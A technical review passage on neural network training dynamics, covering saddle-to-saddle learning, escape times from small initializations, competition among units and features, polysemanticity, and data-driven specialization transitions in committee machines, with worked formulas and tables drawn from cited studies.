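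### When a wide network acts like a narrow one

Zero-gradient points explain where training stalls, and invariant manifolds explain how it gets from one stall to the next. Besides equality between two units, three other relations persist under gradient descent with very small steps once they hold exactly:

- a unit is silent and has zero outgoing weights
- two rectifiers or linear units have proportional weights
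- one linear unit's weights are a combination of other units' weights

Every such relation, including equality, makes one unit redundant. A network of ten units that satisfies seven of these relations can compute only what three units can, no matter how long it trains. Zhang and colleagues call the number of remaining units the effective width.

Suppose training has stalled at a saddle with effective width 3. If a small disturbance breaks exactly one relation, the network moves along an invariant manifold with effective width 4. It can improve there until it reaches the best solution it can find with four units. If four units are not enough for the task, this solution is usually another saddle, where training stalls again. Theorists call this repeated cycle "saddle-to-saddle learning".

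Randomly initialized weights satisfy none of these relations exactly, but they can come close. In *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025) note that the closer the weights are to an invariant manifold, the longer the network behaves like a narrower one. They also prove that in typical two-layer networks with smooth activation functions, the only invariant manifolds that exist for every data set and loss come from symmetry. A particular data set might still create others.

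### Stalls without specialization

A loss curve can have several plateaus even when units are not specializing one by one. Linear networks, for example, learn one direction in the data after another, and all units take part in learning each one.

Consider a two-layer linear network with small initial weights. Early in training, every unit obeys the same equations,

dv/dt = S·u and du/dt = Sᵀ·v,

where S is the matrix of correlations between the desired outputs and the inputs. A singular value decomposition breaks S into pairs of an input direction and an output direction, with strengths s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, called singular values. The part of each unit's weights that lies along pair k grows as exp(s_k·t).

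If all parts start at about ε, the strongest one becomes visible at time ln(1/ε)/s₁. By then the part along pair k has grown only to

ε^(1 − s_k/s₁).

For example, with s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0.5 and ε = 0.0001, the second part is still at 0.01 when the first reaches 1. Every unit is then aligned with the first pair, so the units are nearly proportional to one another and the network acts like a single unit. The loss levels off until the second pair has grown, and then the process repeats.

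Zhang and colleagues tested this account on a linear network with 100 units and three directions to learn. When they made the singular values more equal, the plateaus became shorter. With equal singular values, only the initial plateau remained, and the network then learned all three directions at once.

Larger random initial weights also shortened the plateaus, because training passed farther from the saddles. With initial weights of intermediate size, the plateaus were less distinct, but the network still learned roughly from simple to complex.

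In another test, the initial weights were large but nearly confined to a few directions. This starting point is far from any saddle but close to an invariant manifold. The loss fell immediately and then stalled, so a network can stall even when its initial weights are large.

In networks whose units respond quadratically to their weights, such as simplified attention heads, one unit grows ahead of the others instead.

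### When the pattern fails

Tanh is also S-shaped, but networks with tanh units need not learn by moving from saddle to saddle. Tanh is nearly linear for small weights, so the units first become proportional, as in a linear network. But two proportional tanh units cannot be replaced by one, because tanh(2x) is not 2·tanh(x). The weights are therefore not on an invariant manifold, and nothing steers training towards the saddle of a one-unit network. The soft committee machine also has S-shaped units, but its outgoing weights are fixed and equal. The useful parts of its units become equal rather than just proportional, and equal units lie on an invariant manifold whatever their activation function.

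Large, fully random initial weights usually prevent the pattern too, because they are almost certainly far from every invariant manifold. If a single unit can solve the task, there is no later saddle where training could stall.

Some stalls never end because the network has reached a true local minimum. In *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Arjevani and Field analysed such minima in a teacher–student setup with ReLU neurons, d inputs and d perpendicular teacher neurons. In the correct solution, student neuron i responds only to input i, so the weights stay the same if we reorder the neurons and the inputs in the same way. Many of the bad minima keep all or part of this symmetry.

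In one family of minima, each student neuron's overlap with its own teacher neuron approaches −1 as d grows. These minima have the full symmetry of the correct solution, but ordinary training does not seem to find them. In another family, all but one of the student neurons come to match their teacher neurons, and the remaining one breaks part of the symmetry. The loss at these minima shrinks as 1/d.

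Adding neurons can turn such minima into saddles. One extra neuron is enough for the fully symmetric family. The family with an odd neuron has minima from d = 6 upwards. With one extra neuron, it still has minima from d = 8 upwards, but with two, they all become saddles.

The loss stays essentially the same when this happens, but it can now fall in new directions. In the fully symmetric family, the curvature along these directions approaches about −0.0075 for large d, so λ in the escape formula would be only 0.0075. A deviation of 0.01 would then need about 600 units of training time to become visible. The extra neuron therefore lets training escape a point where it would otherwise stay permanently, but only after a long stall.

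### Deep networks

Deep networks also have the inherited zero-gradient points and invariant manifolds, but Zhang and colleagues analyzed how training moves between them only in two-layer networks. Proofs for deep nonlinear networks mostly concern the first escape, from the saddle where all weights are zero.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, showed that ln(1/ε) is the right escape law only when two layers start small. They studied deep networks with smooth activation functions in which the first r layers start at scale ε and the rest at ordinary scale. A simplified version with one weight per layer shows why r matters. Let all r small weights equal w. The gradient for any one of them contains the product of the other r − 1, so

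dw/dt ≈ Γ · w^(r−1),

where Γ is the strength of the linear correlation between inputs and targets. If r = 2, growth is proportional to size and therefore exponential. If r is larger, the other small weights suppress the gradient, and growth is much slower at first. Taking Γ = 1 and counting w = 0.1 as escape, the equation gives these times:

| Layers that start small | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
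| 1 | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

Rawal and DeWeese proved that full networks follow the same laws up to a constant factor. The escape time stays bounded for r = 1, grows as ln(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows as 1/ε^(r−2) for r ≥ 3. Layers that start at ordinary scale affect only the constant. In experiments with images of handwritten digits and small photographs, they fixed this constant from one initialization scale for each r, and the formula then closely predicted escape times at other scales.

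The theory applies only when Γ is positive. In the |x| task, the correlation at x = 1 cancels the correlation at x = −1, so Γ is zero and the formula gives no escape time for a smooth network. A task's features can also partly cancel one another, which lengthens the first plateau.

Rawal and DeWeese found that a network with one output first escapes from zero by learning a single mixture of the teacher's features. All the features grow together, in proportions that the teacher and the input distribution fix in advance. The units of the soft committee machine likewise learn the sum of the teacher's directions before the units specialize.

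Rectifiers require a different proof because they are not smooth at zero. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) proves that the later layers of a deep rectifier network have weights close to rank one along the fastest direction out of the zero saddle, so each of these layers passes on essentially one pattern. The bound on the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest shrinks with depth, as 1/ℓ^(1/4) in layer ℓ. This guarantee is weak, because halving the bound takes a layer 16 times deeper.

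The same researchers constructed a small data set for which the first layer has rank two in the fastest escape, while all later layers have rank one. In linear networks and in deep networks with smooth activation functions, every layer has rank one at the first escape.

Bantzis and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that training then visits further saddles and that the number of patterns passing through the middle layers gradually increases. Zhang and colleagues leave open which layers of a deep network gain effective units at each step. This question is harder for transformers, which combine attention heads, ordinary neurons and skip connections.

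## How does a small head start decide which unit wins?

Random initial weights give some units a slightly better start than others. How much this matters depends on how a unit's growth rate changes with its size. If all units grow by the same percentage per step, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio. If larger units grow by a higher percentage, which is called rich-get-richer growth, a lead of a few percent can turn into a factor of ten or more.

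### Three growth laws

In this example, two units start with sizes 0.010 and 0.009 and grow independently. The rate at which a unit's size v increases is v′. The table shows the second unit's size when the first reaches 1.

| Growth law | Relative growth rate v′/v | Time taken | Size of second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| v′ = v | 1 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| v′ = v² | v | 99 | 0.083 |
| v′ = v³ | v² | about 5,000 | 0.021 |

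Under v′ = v, the solution is v(t) = v(0)·eᵗ. Both units grow a hundredfold, so the ratio between them stays at 0.9.

Under v′ = v², the reciprocal 1/v falls by exactly 1 per unit of time:

1/v(t) = 1/v(0) − t.

The reciprocal of the first unit's value falls from 100 to 1 in 99 units of time. The reciprocal of the second unit's value falls by the same amount in that time, from 111.1 to 12.1, so when the first unit reaches 1, the second has reached 1/12.1, or about 0.083.

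Under v′ = v³, the same argument applies to 1/v², which falls by 2 per unit of time:

1/v(t)² = 1/v(0)² − 2t.

For the first unit this quantity falls from 10,000 to 1. For the second it falls from 12,346 to 2,347, which corresponds to a size of 0.021.

Under the last two laws, smaller initial weights give the leading unit a larger final advantage. If two units start at 0.0010 and 0.0009, then when the first reaches 1, the second has reached 0.9 under v′ = v but only 0.009 under v′ = v².

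The architecture determines which law applies. Suppose a unit contributes v·uᵃ to the output, where u stands for its incoming weights and v for its outgoing weight. While the output is still close to zero, v grows in proportion to uᵃ and u grows in proportion to v·uᵃ⁻¹. If u and v are of similar size, both roughly follow v′ = vᵃ. Zhang and colleagues use this reasoning to sort architectures:

- a = 1: linear networks, including convolutional ones.
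- a = 2: networks whose neurons square their weighted sum, and linear self-attention. The latter is a simplified attention layer without the softmax function, which normally turns scores into attention weights. Its query and key weights multiply each other, so a head's response is quadratic in them.
- a = 3: networks whose neurons cube their weighted sum.

Other units fit this scheme less well. A tanh neuron is almost linear while its weights are small, so it starts under the first law. A rectifier's relative growth rate depends on the direction of its incoming weights but not on their size. An ordinary softmax head with zero query and key weights still attends evenly to all positions, so its output weights can start growing immediately. None of the three laws describes that head's first steps.

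### One quadratic unit at a time

A real unit has many weights, and it isn't obvious that a single number can stand for its size. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this for quadratic units that have a vector of incoming weights u and a single outgoing weight v. While all weights are small, every unit obeys

v′ = uᵀSu and u′ = 2v·Su,

where the matrix S summarizes how the desired output correlates with the data. Their Proposition 5 assumes that S is symmetric and has both positive and negative eigenvalues, and that the initial weights are independent Gaussian numbers with a small standard deviation ε. It concludes that when one unit's weights reach order 1, the weights of all other units are almost surely still of order ε.

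The researchers split u into components along the eigenvectors of S. As the unit grows, these components stay in a fixed relation to one another and to v, so one number describes the unit's whole state. From this number, the researchers calculated how long the unit would take to become large. That time is inversely proportional to the scale of the initial weights, and it differs from unit to unit. They compared orders of magnitude and did not bound every error.

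A component of a unit's initial weights along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue speeds up growth more than an equally large component in another direction, so the unit with the largest initial weights overall does not always win. The sign of v determines whether the positive or the negative eigenvalues help.

Once the first unit has grown, the remaining small units compete in the same way over what is left to learn, which produces the saddle-to-saddle learning described earlier. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that higher powers separate the units at least as strongly. In a simulation with ten cubic neurons and a two-neuron teacher, one neuron was large during the plateau and two were large at the end, while the others stayed near zero.

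### More units, shorter plateaus

A winner pulls far ahead only if its initial lead is large enough. If two units grow according to v′ = v² and start at 0.0100 and 0.0099, the second is already at 0.50 when the first reaches 1, and it needs only one more unit of time to reach 1. A unit that started at 0.009 would need 11.

Adding units to a network adds random starting values, which leaves smaller gaps between neighbouring values. Zhang and colleagues therefore predicted that adding units would shorten the plateaus in quadratic networks. In linear networks, all units learn the strongest direction in the data together, so extra units should make little difference to the plateaus once there are enough units to learn every direction.

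They tested both predictions on tasks with three directions of unequal strength. Adding heads to linear self-attention shortened its plateaus, while adding neurons to a linear network had little effect on its loss curve. When the directions are equally strong, a linear network keeps only its first plateau, but linear self-attention with 25 heads still had several, though they were shorter. Its plateaus come partly from the heads starting out unequal, which changing the data does not fix.

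The conjecture for deeper networks is that the same classification holds if only the unit's own weights are counted. In a three-layer linear network, for example, a neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies its own weights by those of the first layer. But all neurons in its layer share those first-layer weights, so the neuron still counts as linear.

### Several units and several features

When there are several features to learn, a unit can be ahead for one and behind for another. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in High Dimensions for Multi-Spiked Tensor PCA*, Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2024) worked out which unit learns which feature in a problem where this depends only on the initialization.

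Each training example is a noisy array of numbers with q indices (a matrix if q = 2, a cube if q = 3). All the arrays contain the same r hidden, mutually perpendicular directions v₁ to v_r in N dimensions, with strengths λ₁ to λ_r. The algorithm adjusts r vectors x₁ to x_r, which act as the units. It takes one gradient step per example and keeps the vectors mutually perpendicular and of length 1.

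Let mᵢⱼ be the overlap between direction vᵢ and vector xⱼ. From a random start, each overlap is of order 1/√N and at first grows as

mᵢⱼ′ ∝ λᵢ · λⱼ · mᵢⱼ^(q−1).

For q = 3 this is the quadratic law from above. The time an overlap takes to become large is roughly proportional to

1 / (λᵢ · λⱼ · mᵢⱼ(0)^(q−2)),

so the pair with the largest λᵢ · λⱼ · mᵢⱼ(0)^(q−2) finishes first.

Suppose this pair is v₁ and x₃. Since the vectors must stay perpendicular, no other vector can now align with v₁, and x₃ cannot align with any other direction. The overlaps for those combinations shrink, and the remaining pairs carry on. The final assignment therefore follows a simple procedure:

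1. Write λᵢ · λⱼ · mᵢⱼ(0)^(q−2) in a table with one row per direction and one column per vector. Replace negative entries with zero.
2. Find the largest entry. That vector learns that direction.
3. Strike out the entry's row and column, and repeat with what is left.

### A worked example

This example uses q = 3, three directions of strength 1, and N = 10,000, so typical overlaps are about 0.01. The table gives made-up initial overlaps in hundredths.

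| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| v₂ | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| v₃ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The largest entry is 1.5, so x₃ learns v₁. Without the first row and the third column, the largest entry is 1.1, so x₂ learns v₂. That leaves v₃ for x₁.

At the start, x₁ overlaps most with v₁ and least with v₃, yet it ends up learning v₃ because the outcome also depends on the other vectors. The procedure also doesn't find the best overall match. The chosen entries add up to 3.2, while assigning v₁ to x₁, v₂ to x₃ and v₃ to x₂ would give 3.4.

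Now let v₁ be twice as strong as the others. This multiplies the entry for v₁ and x₁ by 4, and the other entries in the first row and first column by 2.

| Round | Equal strengths | v₁ twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₃ learns v₁ (1.5) | x₁ learns v₁ (4.8) |
| 2 | x₂ learns v₂ (1.1) | x₃ learns v₂ (1.4) |
| 3 | x₁ learns v₃ (0.6) | x₂ learns v₃ (0.8) |

The column for x₁ changes because the loss in this problem weights each vector xⱼ by its strength λⱼ, so the vectors are fully interchangeable only when all strengths are equal. In that case, every assignment is equally likely by symmetry until the random start selects one.

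### When the procedure is guaranteed to work

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that for q ≥ 3, the probability that training follows this procedure approaches 1 as N grows. The number of directions must stay fixed, and their strengths must not shrink or grow with N. The learning rate must be small, and the number of examples must be much larger than

log(N) · N^(q−2).

For N = 1,000, this expression is about 6,900 if q = 3 and about 6.9 million if q = 4. In one of their simulations, with q = 3, N = 500 and three directions, 3,200 examples were enough.

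The detailed version of the theorem also requires that the initial overlaps be positive and of order 1/√N, and that the entries of the table differ clearly from one another. An overlap that starts negative stays close to zero if q is odd, but if q is even, the vector can learn the direction with its sign reversed.

The hardest part of the proof is showing that the first winner does not disturb the contest among the others. While the first overlap rises, an overlap that shares neither its row nor its column may fall by at most about log(N)/N. For N = 10,000, this limit is about 0.0009, compared with a typical overlap of 0.01.

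Very unequal strengths can override the random start, so that x₁ learns v₁, x₂ learns v₂ and so on. For q = 3, the theorem that guarantees this with 90% probability requires each strength to be about 145 times the next, even when all initial overlaps are positive. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

When q = 2, there is no rich-get-richer growth; the overlaps grow exponentially, and the initial lead has much less influence. If the strengths differ by fixed factors, each vector learns the direction with the same number, whatever the random start. If the strengths are equal, the vectors together find the space that contains the hidden directions, but no vector needs to match any single direction, because rotating all the vectors within that space leaves the loss unchanged.

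In this model, a vector keeps the direction it has learned. Larger models are more complicated because attention heads can change role late in training and the router of a mixture-of-experts model adds its own feedback loop.

### Frequencies competing inside one neuron

Features can also compete within a single unit. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by p. With p = 23, 15 + 12 gives 4. The main network had 512 rectifier neurons, each with one incoming weight for every number from 0 to 22 and one outgoing weight for every possible answer.

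After training, each neuron's weights formed a wave when plotted against the numbers. The incoming and outgoing weights for number j were close to

α · cos(2πkj/p + φ) and β · cos(2πkj/p + ψ),

with the same frequency k in both. There are 11 possible frequencies for p = 23, and each neuron used only one, although its random initial weights had been a mixture of all of them.

To find out how one frequency takes over, He and colleagues switched to neurons that square their input and gave them small initial weights. Each frequency in a neuron then has an incoming magnitude α, an outgoing magnitude β and a misalignment D = 2φ − ψ, the angle by which its two waves fail to match. Early in training these follow

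- α′ = 2p · α · β · cos D
- β′ = p · α² · cos D
- D′ = −p · (4β + α²/β) · sin D.

The first two equations are again a quadratic growth law, now multiplied by cos D. A frequency with a misalignment of 15° grows at 97% of the full rate, and one with 60° at half the full rate. Beyond 90°, the magnitudes shrink until D falls below 90°. Under the third equation, D moves towards zero faster when the magnitudes are larger, so growth and alignment reinforce each other.

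In the simulations, the winning frequency typically started with a relatively large magnitude and a small misalignment. When the researchers varied both quantities, larger initial magnitudes and smaller initial misalignments led to a larger frequency magnitude after 10,000 steps.

Their Corollary 6.1 proves part of this. It assumes squaring neurons, training with very small steps on all pairs of numbers, and weights so small that the neurons do not yet influence one another. It also assumes that all frequencies in a neuron start with the same magnitude κ in both layers, and that only their phases are random. Then, with probability approaching 1 as p grows, the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment dominates the neuron within a time of order log(p)/(pκ). Because all magnitudes start equal, the corollary does not cover the advantage of a larger initial magnitude, which the simulations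 show.

With 11 random misalignments between 0° and 180°, the smallest is 15° on average and the second smallest 30°. The proof also shows that a frequency that starts out behind another never overtakes it.

### A contest within each neuron

The frequencies compete separately within each neuron. While the weights are small, the network gives nearly the same probability to every answer whatever its neurons do, so each neuron's gradient depends only on its own weights. A network of 512 neurons therefore has 512 separate contests between 11 frequencies. A frequency can win in any number of neurons, and each should win in about 47 on average.

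The network benefits from having many neurons share a frequency. A single neuron's output contains the right answer mixed with errors that depend on its phase. When the neurons' phases are evenly spread, most of these errors cancel. In the trained network, every frequency appeared, and the phases within each were spread almost evenly.

Squaring neurons compete with one another later in training, as Proposition 5 would suggest. He and colleagues found that a few of these neurons, whose initial phases were well aligned, grew much faster than the others and dominated the output, which made training unstable. In contrast, the rectifier neurons ended up with nearly equal magnitudes.

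The losing frequencies do not always disappear by themselves. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained on only 75% of the number pairs and used strong weight decay. By the time the network had memorized the training pairs, each neuron favoured one frequency but contained traces of others. Weight decay then removed these traces, and accuracy on the other 25% of pairs rose.

He and colleagues call their account a "lottery ticket mechanism", a name that recalls the lottery ticket hypothesis proposed by Frankle and Carbin in 2018. Frankle and Carbin hypothesized that a large randomly initialized network contains a much smaller network that can reach similar accuracy when trained alone from the same initial weights. They found such networks by training the large one, removing its smallest weights and resetting the others to their initial values. Their hypothesis covers which connections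 are enough to learn a task but not what any unit will do, and their method finds those connections only after a full training run. He and colleagues make a narrower claim, about modular addition, but they identify each neuron's future frequency from the initial weights.

### Two features on one neuron

In the problem Ben Arous and colleagues studied, the vectors can't learn two directions each, because they must stay perpendicular and there are as many vectors as directions. Ordinary neurons have no such constraint, so the same neuron can have the best start for two unrelated features and end up representing both. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic. The usual explanation for them is that the network has more features to represent than neurons, but Lecomte and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) that they can also arise by chance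 when there are plenty of neurons.

With H neurons, two given features have the same best-placed neuron with probability 1/H. For n features, the expected number of such collisions is

n(n − 1) / (2H).

With 100 features and 400 neurons, that is about 12 collisions, even though there are four neurons per feature. Doubling the neurons halves the collisions, so they become rare only when H approaches n².

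The group's earlier research report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes what happens next in a small network that learns to reproduce its input and has at least as many hidden neurons as there are features. Each training input contains one feature, and a penalty on the total activity of the neurons encourages the network to use few of them. Early in training, the size w of the weight between a feature and a neuron changes roughly as

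w′ = b·w − c.

Here c is the strength of the penalty, and b shrinks towards zero as the network gets better at reconstructing the feature. Without the penalty, all of a feature's weights would grow by the same percentage. The penalty subtracts the same amount from each, which is a larger fraction of a small weight. With b = 1 and c = 0.0095, a weight of 0.010 grows and a weight of 0.009 shrinks to zero. As b falls, the threshold c/b rises and eliminates larger and larger weights, until one neuron is left for the feature. A penalty can produce rich-get-richer growth even where the underlying law is v′ = v.

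The outcome of a collision depends on the signs of the two weights. If the signs match, each feature activates the output meant for the other, and the resulting error pushes both weights down until at least one feature loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the unwanted output is negative, and a rectifier at the output sets it to zero. With no error to separate them, both features stay on the neuron.

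Half of all collisions have opposite signs, so about n²/(4H) neurons should end up with two features, or about six in the example above. Experiments with networks of different widths agreed fairly well with this formula. But the theory mostly treats each feature's contest in isolation, and the researchers could not yet calculate how often the initially largest weight stays largest when features interfere.

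The result also depends on the features appearing one at a time. If two features with opposite signs appeared together, their effects on the shared neuron would partly cancel and the network would make errors. The researchers expect unrelated features to rarely appear together in real data, but they had not tested how often features must do so before the network separates them. They later found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the activity penalty, so the penalty is not essential.

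*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) finds a similar threshold for sparse autoencoders, networks trained to separate the features inside a language model. If the autoencoder has at least n² neurons, each of n features very probably has its own neuron that starts out strongly aligned with it.

In a trained network, it is hard to tell whether a neuron responds to several features by chance or because the layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that mixed responses alone do not settle the question. One would also have to show that the layer represents more recoverable features than it has neurons.

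The distinction matters for attempts to separate the features. Lecomte and colleagues suggest copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing to train. Each copy might then take over one of the features. They had not tried this, and in their model a pair of features with opposite signs causes no error that would drive the copies apart.

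## Is specialization a phase transition in the amount of data?

A network may fail to specialize because training stopped too early, or because the training data contain too little evidence that its units should differ. These causes are hard to separate when training uses each example only once, as in Saad and Solla's analysis, because a longer run also uses more data. To isolate the effect of data, researchers fix a set of examples, train for as long as necessary, and ask which kind of solution is best.

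In several solvable models, the units of the best solution specialize only when the number of training examples exceeds a critical value. With fewer examples, they all do the same job. This change is a phase transition in the physicist's sense, so it is perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinitely large networks.

### Why small data sets favour identical units

With few examples, specialized solutions fit the data only slightly better than unspecialized ones, and there are far more unspecialized ones. Statistical physicists make this tradeoff precise by adding random noise to training. After long noisy training, the probability of a weight setting is proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is the total error on the training examples and the "temperature" T measures the noise. A type of solution can therefore be the most likely because its error is low or because it includes many settings.

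Consider a soft committee machine with N inputs and K units, trained on P examples from a teacher of the same size, with all weight vectors at a fixed length. Let Δ be a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit minus its overlap with any other teacher unit. Unspecialized students have Δ = 0, and perfect ones have Δ = 1. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, analysed such machines under strong noise. For very large K, their formulas give each value of Δ a probability proportional to exp(−NK · F), with

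F(Δ) = α · ε(Δ) − ½ ln(1 − Δ²).

F is the free energy per weight, and the network settles where F is lowest. The number α = P/(NKT) is the number of examples per weight divided by the temperature. The logarithm accounts for the shrinking number of weight settings as Δ grows. The error on new inputs, ε, depends on the activation function:

- S-shaped units: ε = 1/3 − (1 − Δ)/π − (2/π) · arcsin(Δ/2)
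- rectifiers: ε = 1/4 − [√(1 − Δ²) + Δ · arcsin Δ]/(2π)

The next table compares how much specialization reduces the number of available weight settings with how much it lowers the error. Specialization is favored when the benefit of lower error outweighs the loss of weight settings.

| Δ | Cost | Gain for S-shaped units, α = 80 | Gain for rectifiers, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.026 |
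| 0.4 | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| 0.6 | 0.223 | 0.239 | 0.237 |
| 0.8 | 0.511 | 0.587 | 0.435 |

Rectifiers benefit from even a little specialization. S-shaped units benefit only if they specialize a lot.

### Continuous and discontinuous transitions

For small Δ, the penalty is about Δ²/2 and the gain for rectifiers is about αΔ²/(4π), so the gain is larger when α exceeds 2π, or about 6.28. Above this threshold, specialization grows smoothly from zero, which makes the transition continuous. Δ is about 0.11 when α is 1% above the threshold, and 0.5 at α = 8.

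For S-shaped units, the gain is only about αΔ³/(24π). For any α, this is smaller than Δ²/2 when Δ is small enough, so the unspecialized state remains a local minimum of F. A second minimum appears at larger Δ and becomes the lower of the two at α = 69.1. At that point the value of Δ that minimizes F jumps from 0 to about 0.76, so the transition is discontinuous.

When the transition is discontinuous, a network can stay unspecialized even with enough data to make specialization better. To specialize, it has to pass through slightly specialized states with higher F than its starting point. For S-shaped units at α = 80, F is about 0.018 higher at Δ = 0.4 than at Δ = 0. In a network with 5,000 weights, that makes Δ = 0.4 less likely than Δ = 0 by a factor of about e⁹⁰, so noise will almost never carry the network past these states. Physicists call the unspecialized state metastable, as is pure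 water that stays liquid below its freezing point.

### Thresholds in committee machines

Schwarze and Hertz published early work on this kind of transition in 1992 and 1993, using committee machines whose units output only +1 or −1. In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (1998), Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr studied smooth, S-shaped units instead. They found that the transition is continuous with two units, occurring at α = 23.7, and discontinuous with three or more.

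The reason is an extra symmetry. With two student units and two teacher units, swapping the student units turns Δ into −Δ, so both signs must have the same free energy. This rules out a Δ³ term. With three or more units, a negative Δ means that each student unit avoids one teacher unit and shares the others, which is a different kind of solution.

A discontinuous transition has several thresholds:

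| Event | α with 5 units | α with very many units |
|---|---|---|
| A specialized state appears | 44.3 | 61.0 |
| The specialized state becomes the best one | 46.6 | 69.1 |
| The unspecialized state stops being a local minimum | 62.8 | 4πK |

The last threshold grows with the number of units. With 100 units it is about 1,260, so a network could remain unspecialized with 18 times the amount of data at which the specialized state becomes the best one. Even beyond this threshold, Oostwal and colleagues found another poor local minimum, with negative Δ, that never disappears.

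Here α is the number of examples per weight divided by the temperature, so at a temperature of 10, a threshold of 69.1 corresponds to 691 examples per weight. The theory also assumes that every student unit relates to its own teacher unit in the same way, so it excludes states in which only some units have specialized.

Oostwal and colleagues found a continuous transition for any number of rectifiers. It occurs at α = 6.1 for two units, 6.2 for ten and 2π for very many. The thresholds for rectifiers and S-shaped units are not directly comparable, because rescaling an activation function also rescales α.

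Rectifier networks also have a second specialized state, in which each student unit points away from its teacher unit. This state can still match the teacher because max(0, x) = max(0, −x) + x. The reversed unit supplies the first term, and the other units together supply the second. With very many units, both states have exactly the same error. Oostwal and colleagues simulated networks with four units and 50 inputs, starting them slightly biased towards one state or the other, and found similar errors.

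### What happens with less noise

The calculations above assume strong noise, whereas ordinary training tries to make the error as small as possible. Studying that case requires the average of ln Z over all possible data sets, where Z is the sum of exp(−E/T) over all weight settings. Physicists usually compute it with the replica method. They imagine n copies of the network trained on the same data, compute the average of Zⁿ for whole numbers n, and extrapolate to n = 0 using

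average of ln Z = limit of (average of Zⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0.

The extrapolation is not rigorous in general. Most calculations also assume replica symmetry, which means that any two copies are equally similar.

In *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik applied this method to networks with very many S-shaped units. The transition remains discontinuous at lower temperatures. At zero temperature, the best solution switches from poor to perfect when the number of examples equals the number of weights. The unspecialized state stays locally stable no matter how many examples there are.

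They then trained a network with 150 inputs and ten units by stochastic gradient descent, using five examples per weight, five times the zero-temperature threshold. Training still stalled in unspecialized states as well as specialized ones. At learning rates below about 2, the errors on these plateaus agreed well with the theory, even though the theory describes equilibrium, not gradient descent.

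For rectifiers at low temperature, two replica calculations disagree. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, found that the transition is continuous at every temperature, with a threshold of

P/(NK) = 2πT + (π − 2)/2.

This gives 6.9 examples per weight at T = 1, 1.2 at T = 0.1 and 0.57 at T = 0. In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, by contrast, Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025) found a continuous transition at moderate temperature but a discontinuous one near zero.

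Afanah and Rosenow give the student's weight vectors the correct length in advance, while Pérez Ortiz and colleagues let the lengths vary and apply weight decay. This difference may explain why their results disagree, but neither study tests whether it does. Both calculations assume replica symmetry, which may fail at low temperature.

Pérez Ortiz and colleagues describe a third solution, which they call memorization. Two students that train on the same data from different starting points develop units that match each other but none of the teacher's. The students have learned a pattern in the particular training examples rather than in the task. When there is little noise and weight decay is weak, memorization replaces the symmetric state as the best solution on small data sets.

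### What the data allow and what training finds

A data set can contain enough information to determine a specialized solution that no fast algorithm can find. Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, studied this problem using approximate message passing, a fast algorithm that repeatedly updates estimates of the weights. For some amounts of data, a low error was possible in principle but the algorithm did not reach it. They regard this as strong evidence, though not a proof, that no efficient algorithm exists for those cases. They also proved the replica formula for this model under one technical assumption.

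Gradient descent shows a similar gap. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues trained networks with 500 inputs and ten units, for a total of 5,000 weights. From random initial weights, gradient descent reached the specialized solution only at about 2.3 examples per weight (11,500 examples) with rectifiers and 2.5 (12,500 examples) with S-shaped units, both well above the predicted thresholds. With fewer examples, it usually ended in the memorization state.

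When the researchers started noisy training close to the teacher's weights, the network stayed specialized with much less data. So the specialized solutions existed but were hard to reach. The figures are rough, because each experiment used a single data set and gradient descent ran only once per setting.

### Wide and deep networks

Most committee-machine theory assumes far fewer units than inputs, while modern networks are often about as wide as their inputs or wider. In *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, Afanah and Rosenow (2025) tried to cover both cases with one theory for rectifiers under strong noise. If the teacher has far fewer units than inputs, the transition stays near α = 2π, even when the student has more units than inputs. If the teacher and student both have a number of units comparable to the number of inputs, the error falls smoothly,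 without a sharp transition.

The transition may be missing because of the approximation. To handle wide networks, the theory replaces the individual overlaps with sums and averages, and it measures specialization by the sum of a student unit's squared overlaps with all teacher units. If there are as many perpendicular teacher units as inputs, this sum equals 1 whether the student unit matches one teacher unit or mixes all of them, so the theory cannot detect specialization.

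Other calculations do find a transition in wide networks. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, studied networks whose width is proportional to the number of inputs, with about as many examples as weights. They asked how well an ideal learner could do if it knew the teacher's architecture and the distribution of the teacher's weights. They found a discontinuous transition as the amount of data grows. Before it, the learner finds only certain nonlinear combinations of the teacher's weights, and its error falls slowly. At the transition, the learner begins to align with the teacher's individual units, and its error falls faster.

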